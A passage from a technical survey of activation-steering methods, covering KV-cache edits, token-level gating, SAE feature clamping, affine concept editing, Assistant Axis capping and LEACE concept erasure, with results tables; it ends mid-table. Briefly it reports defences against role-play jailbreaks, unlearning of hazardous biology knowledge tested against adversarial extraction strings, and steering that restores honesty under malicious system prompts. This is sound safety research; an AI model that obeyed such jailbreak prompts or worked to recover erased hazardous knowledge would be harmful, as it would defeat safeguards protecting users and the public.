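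Steering only the response can also reduce the intended effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tried to restore good behaviour in models whose system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's message, told them to be dishonest or dismissive. In Qwen3.6-27B, steering all tokens raised honesty and compassion scores to about 80 at best, while steering only the response raised honesty to about 50 and compassion to about 65 at best. The paper's explanation is that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts to write. If so, the best tokens to steer depend on where the unwanted behaviour comes from.

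### Editing the cache

A transformer caches each token's keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them when later tokens attend to that token. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edit this cache once, after the prompt and before the answer. At every layer, they add one difference in means to the last prompt token's cached keys and another to its cached values.

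The timing of an edit changes how it spreads. When you steer the residual stream, the added vector passes through all later layers, and you add it again at the next token. When you edit the cache, the keys and values have already been computed, so an edit at one layer does not alter the cached entries at the next. The edit affects the answer only when later tokens attend to the edited one. Belitsky and colleagues argue that this prevents the edit from building up across layers and tokens.

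Cache steering was used to encourage step-by-step reasoning in six models with up to 8 billion parameters. It beat ordinary activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons across four reasoning tests. Three of the five exceptions were on GSM8K, including Qwen2 0.5B, which scored 18.0% with cache steering and 23.8% with activation steering. The tests did not cover side effects on the models' tone or refusals.

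Researchers disagree about whether to edit the keys. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers only the values, reporting that coherence dropped to 27% when an edit changed both keys and values. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that editing keys worked better than editing values. The operations were different, which may explain the conflict. The second method multiplies a key by a number, which keeps its direction and strengthens or weakens its existing matches with queries, whereas adding a vector to a key can change which queries match it. Keys, unlike values, also encode a token's position through a rotation, so a vector added to keys at other positions may have the wrong orientation.

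### Choosing tokens under a fixed budget

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that asking for a behaviour in the prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Steering every token equally therefore imitates prompting poorly, and many of those edits may be unnecessary.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) tested steering at randomly chosen tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity from steering all of them. For emotions, steering 70% of the tokens achieved over 75% of the full effect. Perplexity and repetition in Gemma 2 2B rose with the share of tokens steered, so skipping tokens at random preserved some fluency while giving up little of the target effect. Steering every token at a lower strength might have done the same, since steering the remaining half added so little.

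Eshraghi and colleagues also compared editing scattered tokens with editing a block at the start. At a nominal rate of one half, scattered edits raised fear in Llama about twice as much as edits to the first 32 tokens. This does not show that scattering is better, because the scattered version edited half of all tokens, while the block version edited at most 32 tokens per text, and only in half of the texts.

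A second study by the same group fixed the number of edits. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) kept the vector and its strength constant and changed only the choice of tokens. Their simpler rule, CFP, steers the tokens whose activations align least with the desired behaviour. The other, CLABS, also considers recent tokens. It steers each token with probability

p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

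where e is the current shortfall in alignment, ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, and the constants set the budget and the weight of each term. (If p falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the method uses the nearer limit.) A text that keeps drifting away from the target thus receives more edits than one with a single stray token.

The table shows how a steering vector meant to reduce toxicity affected Gemma 2 2B while it followed ordinary instructions. The last column shows how often the judge, GPT-5-mini, preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

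| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| Random half | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half, where the model is least certain of the next token | 28.1 | 54.0% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |

CFP and CLABS differed in perplexity by much less than the error of about 2.5 points, but both kept perplexity much lower than choosing tokens at random did. They also changed behaviour more. At the smallest budgets, their effect on toxicity and emotion was two to three times that of steering at random or uncertain tokens. Both methods had a larger target effect and did less damage with the same number of equal pushes, which is good evidence that they are selective, although effect and damage were measured on different prompts.

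The result fits the idea that some damage comes from pushing activations outside their usual range. Suppose alignment normally lies between −2 and 2, and each edit adds 3. A token at −2 moves to 1, which is within that range, but a token at 1 moves to 4, which is outside it. Editing only tokens like the first keeps the activations in the range that later layers can handle.

### A strength for each token

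Instead of steering a token fully or not at all, DSAS sets a strength between 0 and 1. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a logistic classifier at each layer to separate sentences with the unwanted behaviour from neutral ones. Its estimated probability becomes the gate:

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x + b))

where θ and b are what the classifier learns. The final activation is a mixture, with weight g on the edited activation and 1 − g on the original. The gate therefore works with any edit, including clamping, and not only with addition.

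The classifier needs little data. In the toxicity experiments, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, and reduced their activations to the five directions in which they vary most. Nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic, so they trained on each sentence's average activation, although the model applies the gate to individual tokens. If the classifier can't separate the two groups, g stays near 0.5 everywhere, which gives ordinary steering at about half strength.

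To compare methods, they looked for each method's least toxic setting that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by no more than 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%. The table shows toxicity in per cent at those settings.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference in means, no gate | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
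| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Difference in means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

DSAS improved on the ungated vector in all three models. CAST and AlphaSteer did not, and in Gemma the ungated vector reduced toxicity far more than CAST. A gate can fail by staying closed too often. If it stays closed on 40% of toxic prompts, stronger steering won't help on those prompts. CAST left Gemma's perplexity and MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, which would fit a gate that seldom opened.

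### Damage where the gate is open

Gating whole prompts makes side effects rarer but no milder, because once a prompt passes CAST's test, the model receives the same vector at the same strength as it would without a gate. This may matter little for refusal, since a correct refusal is short and needs no reasoning. But when the aim is to make an answer less toxic or less biased, the model still has to write a good answer while steered.

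Gating can even make the damage worse on the inputs that are still steered, because it allows stronger steering without raising the average damage. Take the gate from the base-rate example, which opens on 2.93% of inputs, and suppose that damage grows with the square of the strength. Doubling the strength quadruples the damage on each steered input, but the average over all inputs is still only 4 × 2.93%, or about 12%, of what ungated steering would cause at the original strength.

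An example from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues shows this pattern. They steered a model away from bananas, a harmless substitute for toxic content, at strength 1 without a gate and strength 2 with DSAS, the gated method. Given a story about an old man in a forest, the model wrote about computer code with the ungated difference-in-means vector but continued the story with DSAS. Given a word problem about a monkey that eats bananas, it wrote fluently with the ungated vector but still mentioned bananas. With DSAS it avoided bananas but produced broken text about numbers and file names. These are single samples, but the tests on Wikipedia and MMLU would not have revealed the broken text, because the gate is meant to stay low on such inputs.

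### Gates for single dimensions

Reducing damage on the inputs that do get steered requires a change to the edit itself. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, keep a token gate such as CAST or DSAS and add a gate for each dimension, meaning each of the numbers that make up the activation. The edit becomes

x′ = x + αg(x)(m∘v)

where m is a list of zeros and ones, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A dimension gets a 1 only if it passes two tests.

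GAPS runs the separability test once, in advance. For each dimension, the test estimates the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. A probability of 0.5 means that the dimension carries no information about the behaviour. GAPS keeps a dimension if the estimate is more than seven standard deviations from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, that means an estimate below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

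GAPS runs its posterior test at every token. It models each dimension's values as two bell curves, one for unwanted text and one for wanted text, and edits the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted-text curve. For example, if the curves have equal widths and means of 2 (unwanted) and 0 (wanted), GAPS edits a value of 1.5 but not a value of 0.4.

Fereidouni and colleagues used a capability budget similar to the DSAS study's, but measured the model's probability for the correct MMLU option instead of its accuracy. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations, with perplexity on Wikipedia in brackets.

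| Gate | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.52 (16.06) | 6.42 (13.43) |
| DSAS | 3.52 (15.76) | 4.06 (13.80) |
| DSAS and separability test | 2.06 (16.34) | 3.18 (14.01) |
| DSAS and posterior test | 1.26 (15.29) | 1.86 (14.08) |
| DSAS and both tests (GAPS) | 0.48 (16.54) | 2.32 (14.07) |

The lowest figure, 0.48%, came with higher perplexity than DSAS alone, so part of that gain may come from using more of the budget. In Gemma, the result for the posterior test alone is stronger evidence of an improvement, because toxicity and perplexity were both lower than with DSAS and MMLU barely changed. In Qwen, adding the separability test to the posterior test made toxicity slightly worse. On the task of stopping the models from mentioning concepts such as babies or churches, GAPS reduced mentions to 53% of the original level in Gemma and 59% in Qwen, compared with 68% and 66%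 for DSAS.

The posterior test assumes that unwanted and wanted text are equally common, which Fereidouni and colleagues list as a limitation. If only 1% of text is unwanted, a value has to be more than 99 times as likely under the unwanted curve as under the wanted one before the text is probably unwanted. If the unwanted curve has a mean of 2, the wanted curve has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the cutoff rises from 1 to 3.3, which is above the average for unwanted text. A single dimension would then rarely justify an edit, although weak evidence from many dimensions combined might.

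Removing some dimensions also changes the steering vector's direction, which can create overlap with other features as well as remove it. Let v = (3, 4), and suppose another feature has the direction (0.8, −0.6). Their dot product is zero, so adding v doesn't change that feature's readout. If GAPS switches off the second dimension, the edit becomes (3, 0) and raises the readout by 2.4. Features generally don't line up with single dimensions, so editing fewer dimensions doesn't necessarily make the edit more selective. Fereidouni and colleagues measured capability on Wikipedia text and exam questions, where the token gate should already be low, so their results don't show how the extra gates affect the quality of steered answers.

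## Is it safer to set a feature to a value than to add to it?

Adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, which is why a gate can help. With some other edits, the size of the change depends on the activation, even without a gate. If you set a feature to a chosen value, an activation that already has that value doesn't change, and one far from it changes a lot.

### Four operations on one coordinate

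Let â be a direction of length 1, and let s = x·â be the activation's coordinate along it. Four common edits change this coordinate to a new value s′ and leave the rest of the activation alone:

x′ = x + (s′ − s)â

They differ only in how they choose s′:

- Adding a constant k gives s′ = s + k.
- Setting to zero, which is directional ablation, gives s′ = 0.
- Setting to a chosen value c gives s′ = c.
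- Capping gives s′ = c if s is past the limit c, and otherwise s′ = s. An upper cap lowers values above c, and a lower cap raises values below it.

Suppose the coordinate averages 5 on inputs without a concept and 9 on inputs with it, and we want to remove the concept. The table shows the new value for three inputs.

| Value before the edit | Subtract 4 | Set to 0 | Set to 5 | Upper cap at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
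| 3 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 (typical without the concept) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 (typical with the concept) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Subtracting 4, setting to 5 and capping at 5 all have the same intended effect, since each lowers the coordinate to 5 on a typical input with the concept. On an ordinary input, where the coordinate is already 5, subtracting 4 moves it to 1 and zeroing moves it to 0, but setting it to 5 doesn't change it. On an input at 3, setting raises the coordinate to 5, while the cap has no effect.

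Suppose the values in each group vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. On ordinary inputs, the mean squared change is then 16 for subtracting, 26 for zeroing, 1 for setting to 5 and 0.5 for capping. On inputs with the concept, it is 16 for subtracting and about 17 for setting and capping. Like a gate, setting and capping reduce the change on inputs that didn't need the edit, but not on the others.

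They also don't avoid overlap between features. If another feature has direction b, all four operations change its readout by (s′ − s)(â·b). Setting the coordinate to 5 interferes less on ordinary inputs only because it moves the coordinate less.

Setting a feature to a value makes its coordinate the same on every input. Any information in the difference between a 3 and a 7 is lost, including whatever overlapping features contributed to it. Zeroing loses the same information. An upper cap keeps the differences below the limit, and adding keeps them all.

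### Affine concept editing

Directional ablation treats zero as the absence of a concept, but in the example the concept is absent at 5. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose derived affine concept editing (ACE), an edit that accounts for this difference.

Let r⁻ be the average activation on examples without a behaviour, r⁺ the average on examples with it, and r = r⁺ − r⁻ the usual difference in means. The edit has a setting α that should meet two conditions. At α = 0, the edited activations should on average match the examples without the behaviour, and at α = 1 they should match the examples with it. In the example, the new coordinate therefore has to be 5 at α = 0 and 9 at α = 1, which gives s′ = 5 + 4α. Written with vectors, the edit is

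x′ = x − proj(x) + proj(r⁻) + αr

where proj takes the component along r. The first two terms are directional ablation, the third restores the ordinary value, and the fourth adds as much of the behaviour as you want.

The reference point r⁻ makes a given α mean the same thing on every input. With plain addition, α = 1 moves an ordinary input from 5 to 9, but an input that already has the behaviour from 9 to 13. Arditi and colleagues had tried ablating the direction and then adding r. In the example, that would put both inputs at 4, below the ordinary value of 5.

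In tests on ten models, ACE made refusal depend more on the setting and less on the request than addition did, though the best settings were slightly below 0 and slightly above 1. Replacing the ablation step with least-squares erasure, which is more thorough, did not help in preliminary tests.

The RWKV model that wrote nonsense after directional ablation wrote coherent text with ACE. RWKV is a recurrent network, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that zeroing was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2. At a given layer, ablation and ACE with α = 0 both replace the coordinate with a constant, so they lose the same information and differ only in which constant they use. The nonsense therefore probably came from pushing the activations outside their usual range. However,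 the evidence for coherence is a comparison of sample outputs, and the tests scored refusal but not the effect on the models' other abilities.

### Clamping an SAE feature

Setting an SAE feature to a chosen value is called clamping. To clamp feature j to the value c, one takes four steps:

1. Encode the activation x into feature values z, and decode them into a reconstruction x̂.
2. Record the reconstruction error, x − x̂.
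3. Replace zⱼ with c and decode again.
4. Add the error back.

Everything except feature j then cancels out, which leaves

x′ = x + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

where dⱼ is the feature's decoder vector. If the feature has a value of 2 and we clamp it to 10, the edit adds 8 units of dⱼ.

Step 4 matters because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so without the error term, an edit could discard up to about a third of the variance at every token, even where it changed no feature.

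Clamping a feature to zero switches it off. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) does this by subtracting the feature's current contribution, zⱼdⱼ, directly from the activation. Unlike directional ablation, this doesn't change the activation when the feature is inactive. The SAE's decoder adds a constant to every reconstruction, so zero represents the feature's absence, much as the reference point does in ACE.

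Clamping an inactive feature to c is the same as adding c times its decoder vector. When researchers steer towards a concept on unrelated text, the feature is usually inactive. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had between 1 and 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

Their clamping experiments set each feature to a multiple of the highest value they had observed for it. With a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at 10 times its maximum, Claude identified itself as the bridge. With a feature for addition at 5 times its maximum, Claude answered 3 when asked to run a function that multiplied 1 by 2, and explained that the function returned a sum. With a feature for errors in code at 3 times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for correct code. With the same feature at −5 times its maximum, it ignored a real bug and gave the output that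 the corrected code would have produced.

These examples show that clamping can have specific effects, but Templeton and colleagues did not rigorously compare it with other steering methods. They also clamped features to extreme values that ordinary text never produced, such as 10 times a feature's maximum or below zero. Setting the feature was safe in the worked example because 5 was an ordinary value, and clamping to extreme values loses that advantage.

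### Off-target effects in Claude

Anthropic's follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), is a quantitative study of 29 features related to social bias and politics. It describes the edit as adding a constant in the feature's direction, but refers to the earlier work for the exact method, which was clamping. Adding and clamping give different results only on tokens where the feature was already active.

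Durmus and colleagues (2024) varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on a set of medical research questions changed relatively little between −5 and 5 for all of the features, but dropped sharply outside that range. In an example from their appendix, they steered a feature for awareness of gender bias at a factor of 12, and Claude wrote about elementary school teachers instead of completing a sentence about a nurse.

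Even between −5 and 5, steering had side effects on other kinds of bias. Raising the gender-bias feature from one end of the range to the other increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50% and anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. But features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. The neutrality feature also slightly lowered accuracy on the bias test.

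The abortion feature's effect on immigration answers may reflect a learned association between the two subjects, since prompting had a similar effect. When Durmus and colleagues told Claude to hold generally pro-abortion-rights views, it gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time, compared with 51.5% when they told it to hold generally anti-abortion views. But a prompt for strongly pro-abortion-rights views gave 40.9%, so the pattern was not entirely regular. If the association is real, setting the feature to a value instead of adding to it would not remove the side effect.

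Clamping can also reduce abilities that have little to do with the target behaviour. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that feature steering made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more safe requests and score lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so refusals do not explain the lower scores. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues also found that feature steering substantially lowered performance even when it controlled the target behaviour.

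### Clamping to remove knowledge

Unlearning is a natural use for clamping, because it aims to suppress one subject and leave everything else alone. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to stop two small Gemma models from answering WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology. They set a selected feature to a fixed negative value at every token where it was active and left it at zero elsewhere.

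They first tested a single feature in Gemma 2B that was active on text about evolution and natural selection. When they clamped it to 0, the model still gave the right answer to one question with a probability above 99%. The answer began to change when they clamped the feature to between −10 and −15. At around −20, the model chose a wrong answer with a probability above 99%. The loss on ordinary web text had barely risen by then, and accuracy on four unrelated MMLU subjects did not fall until the value was below −30.

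The feature is zero when its subject is absent, so clamping it to zero corresponds to setting the coordinate to 5 in the worked example. This was the gentlest option, but it didn't work, possibly because other features carried the same information. The edit that worked set the feature to a negative value about twice the size of its highest observed value, which looks more like disrupting the model's computation than removing a concept from it.

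In a control experiment, Farrell and colleagues used the biology features to decide when to intervene, but pushed the activations along the decoder vectors of randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and increased the loss on web text, so the original directions mattered. In Gemma 2B, the random directions worked about as well as the original ones. It may be that the features in that model mainly detected the subject, and that any large push would then spoil the answer.

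They also compared clamping with scaling, which multiplies the feature's value by a negative number. Clamping removed a similar amount of knowledge with fewer side effects, especially when they edited several features at once. This makes sense if large changes do the most damage. Multiplying by −10 turns a value of 1 into −10 and a value of 10 into −100, whereas clamping sets both to the same value.

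Clamping still compared poorly with RMU, a method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. In Gemma 2 2B, both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge, but clamping lowered accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did. Clamping seemed to damage the model's prediction of web text less, so the ranking depends on which side effect one measures.

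In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried to make the clamp act less often. They found that feature values were rarely exactly zero, so a rule that acts on any positive value acts too often. Weak activations are also less reliable signs of a concept. For example, Templeton and colleagues noticed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

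The first of their two methods, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly and then clamps the biology features as before. The second, Refusal Clamp, only checks whether any biology feature passes the threshold. If one does, the method sets one other feature, labelled as related to refusal, to a large negative value. The table shows each method's results on Gemma 2 2B at its best setting. Guessing would score 25% on both tests.

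| Method | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Accuracy on four MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two accuracies into one score by multiplying the share of above-chance MMLU performance that survives by the share of above-chance WMDP-Bio performance that disappears. Refusal Clamp scored 0.823, RMU 0.807 and Clamp Prime 0.796. Refusal Clamp scored highest because it removed the most knowledge, although it also lowered MMLU accuracy the most. RMU and Clamp Prime are easier to compare because they removed nearly the same amount of knowledge, and RMU preserved more MMLU accuracy. The researchers add that their choice of training data may have favoured clamping on subjects close to biology, such as human aging.

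Refusal Clamp set its feature to −500, so the size of the change may have mattered more than the feature's meaning. Repeating the random-direction test with this method would help settle that. When the researchers searched for a string of characters that would make the edited model reveal its answers, the model produced gibberish, as did the RMU model. That is good for security, but it also means harmless questions that trigger the clamp could get useless answers.

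### Capping along the Assistant Axis

A cap can avoid extreme values by changing activations only when they leave a chosen range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used one in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chat models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had models answer questions both normally and while playing characters from a list of 275, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the normal answers minus the average for the answers in which the model fully took on a character.

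Activations drifted towards the role-playing end of this axis in conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature, and the models were more likely to behave harmfully there. Lu and colleagues therefore set a lower cap τ on the coordinate along the axis:

x′ = x − v·min(x·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the coordinate is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If τ is 5 and the coordinate is 3, the minimum is −2, so the edit adds 2 units of v.

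To choose τ, they measured the coordinate in 912,000 answers, most of them in character, and compared caps at four percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capabilities. Capping one layer had no useful effect, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, at every token.

Lu and colleagues tested the capped models on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores on four capability tests (following instructions, general knowledge, school arithmetic and emotional intelligence) barely changed, and rose slightly with some settings. This is one of the better results for any steering method, but they chose the settings using the same tests, so the trade-off would probably look slightly worse on new tests.

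The capability tests may also miss the most likely side effects. Requests for a particular author's voice moved the coordinate towards the role-playing end, so a cap could make a model worse at writing fiction or playing a harmless character. None of the four tests measures these skills. Instructions and arithmetic problems tend to keep the model in its assistant role, where the cap has less effect.

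The cap also affects some ordinary answers. Lu and colleagues note that the 25th percentile is close to the average coordinate of the model's normal answers. If those answers are spread evenly around their average, the cap raises the coordinates of about half of them, mostly by small amounts.

A cap also relies on the ordinary value being the same across different kinds of input. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) tested this in Qwen 3 32B with 31 languages. With an English axis and an English threshold, the average normal answer was above the cap only in English. In the other 30 languages it was below, so the cap would alter typical answers that showed no sign of role-playing. The languages with the least text on the web were generally the furthest below.

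The direction of the axis varied too. When Yoo and colleagues computed it separately for each language, its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two independent runs in Swahili had a cosine of 0.89 with each other, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Swahili and English. A cap computed from English could therefore have both the wrong limit and the wrong direction for other languages. The study measured where the activations were but did not test whether capping them made the answers worse. ACE could have the same problem, because its reference point is also an average over a particular set of examples.

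### Clamping and adding at the same target effect

None of these studies compares the side effects of clamping and adding when both produce the same target effect. Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with scaling. Lu and colleagues steered by adding the axis in some experiments, but their capability tests compared capping with no edit.

The closest test is in AxBench, where Wu and colleagues varied the strength of both adding and clamping for SAE features in Gemma 2. Clamping was less effective, but the overall score doesn't show which edit does less damage when the concept is equally present. They also tried clamping a feature only when its value was below the target, which made no significant difference. This is expected at high strengths, because a feature's value is never above a target that exceeds its maximum.

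In theory, the answer depends on what causes the side effects. Suppose a feature has a maximum of 10 on ordinary text, and in one text its value is 0 on half the tokens and 6 on the other half. Clamping it to 8 and adding 5 both raise its average to 8. Clamping changes the two groups by 8 and 2, for a mean squared change of 34, while adding changes both by 5, for a mean squared change of 25. Adding is therefore safer if the damage comes from overlap with other features and grows with the square of the change. But adding also raises the second group to 11, above the feature's usual maximum, so clamping is safer if the damage comes from leaving the usual range.

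## What is the smallest edit that erases a concept?

Directional ablation starts from a direction to remove. Concept erasure instead looks for the smallest change to the activations that stops any classifier in a chosen class from detecting the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) solved this problem exactly for linear classifiers in *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure.

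### When linear classifiers fail

A linear classifier bases its prediction on a score w·x + b, where x is an activation. If the average activation is the same for texts with a concept and texts without it, the average score is also the same, whatever w and b are. Belrose and colleagues prove that in this case no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. They also prove that if the average activations differ, some linear classifier does better than a constant guess.

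The first proof assumes a convex loss, such as the usual one for logistic regression. Then replacing every activation in a group with the group's average never increases the classifier's average loss. If the two groups have the same average, this makes every activation the same vector, so the classifier has the same output for all of them.

The averages are equal exactly when z has zero covariance with every coordinate of the activation. Let c be the list of these covariances. For a yes-or-no concept, c points in the same direction as the difference in means, so erasing the concept means making c zero.

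Adding a steering vector can't erase a concept because it moves both averages by the same amount, so a classifier with an adjusted b detects the concept as well as before. Ablating the difference in means makes c zero, but it usually changes the activations more than necessary.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

An affine edit x′ = Px + b changes the covariances from c to Pc, so it erases the concept exactly when Pc = 0. Many matrices P satisfy this condition. LEACE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change, which it computes in three steps:

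1. Whiten the activations. Subtract their mean μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. Every direction now has a variance of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Project the whitened activation onto Wc, the direction in which it covaries with the concept.
3. Unwhiten the result by multiplying by W⁻¹, and subtract it from the original activation.

For a yes-or-no concept, the three steps reduce to

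x′ = x − (w·(x − μ))c, where w = Σ⁻¹c / (c·Σ⁻¹c)

The vector w points in the direction of the best least-squares predictor of z. LEACE therefore moves the activation along the difference in means, as directional ablation does, but uses a different readout to set the distance.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with

x₁ = 0.8x₂ + 0.6z

where x₂ and z are independent and both have mean 0 and variance 1. Only x₁ covaries with z, so c = (0.6, 0). Ablation sets x₁ to 0, a mean squared change of 1, and so also deletes 0.8x₂, which has nothing to do with the concept. In LEACE, w·x works out as (x₁ − 0.8x₂)/0.6, which is exactly z. The edit subtracts 0.6z and leaves x₁ = 0.8x₂, a mean squared change of 0.36.

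Ablation is an orthogonal projection, so it moves each point to the line x₁ = 0 by the shortest route. But the condition Pc = 0 only requires points to move parallel to c, and they can land on any line that isn't parallel to c. LEACE uses the line x₁ = 0.8x₂, which is closer to the data. Points don't meet this line at a right angle, so the projection is oblique.

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the activations' component along the classifier's weights, and repeats until new classifiers can't detect the concept. In the example, the first classifier's weights point along (1, −0.8). Removing that component leaves 0.23z in x₁ and adds 0.29z to x₂, so the concept is still detectable. A second round removes the only remaining dimension.

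| Edit | Activation after the edit | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | 1 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 0.36 |

The example favours LEACE because the part of x₁ unrelated to the concept can be computed exactly from x₂. If that part were noise uncorrelated with every other coordinate, LEACE would also have to set x₁ to 0. Belrose and colleagues derive a second version for when each input's true label is available during the edit. This version could subtract 0.6z even in the noise case.

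LEACE also provably minimises the mean squared change however the directions are weighted, whereas COAST has to estimate such weights from the covariance of activations. The result holds even when only one direction is counted, so no affine edit that erases the concept produces a smaller mean squared change in any other feature's readout than LEACE does. This sets a minimum for the disturbance to readouts, though a small change in a readout can still have a large effect on behaviour.

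### Gender and grammar in BERT

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on BERT, a small language model from 2018. They erased gender from its final activations for short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession from the edited activations. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and logistic classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance. The typical gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier was right about them fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

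When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference between men and women also rose, to 0.158. LEACE makes the average score equal for men and women overall, but not within each profession, so a retrained classifier can still treat male and female nurses differently.

They then erased part of speech, such as noun or verb, using 18 categories. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, because the last category follows from the other 17. INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than if it always guessed the most common category. Stopping earlier would do less damage but leave more of the concept. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that INLP was most reliable after removing 8 dimensions, when it scored 0.78 for selectivity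 but only 0.33 for completeness.

The choice of method also affects conclusions about the model. Erasing part of speech with INLP harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, which would suggest that the model relies on it most there. With LEACE, the largest effect was at layer 11.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared the methods on three grammatical properties. The table shows the percentage of the time that BERT still predicted the right word. Orthogonal projection here removes the differences between category means, so it is directional ablation with more than one direction.

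| Edit | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 categories | Part of speech, 12 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Orthogonal projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random directions, as many as for LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Random directions, as many as for INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than removing the same number of random directions, so its results aren't evidence that BERT uses those properties. New classifiers were about equally bad at detecting each property after LEACE as after orthogonal projection, but BERT's predictions were 3 to 7 points more accurate after LEACE. That difference is a side effect of orthogonal projection that LEACE avoids.

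### Erasing a concept at every layer

Later layers may restore an erased concept, so Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit an eraser at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, fit the next eraser there, and so on through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model might not fully erase the concept, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

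They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. They compared LEACE with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which uses an orthogonal projection to remove the directions that covary with the concept. SAL doesn't correct for correlations between features and has no constant term. The last row of the table gives the loss of a predictor that uses only the overall frequency of each token, without context.

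| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
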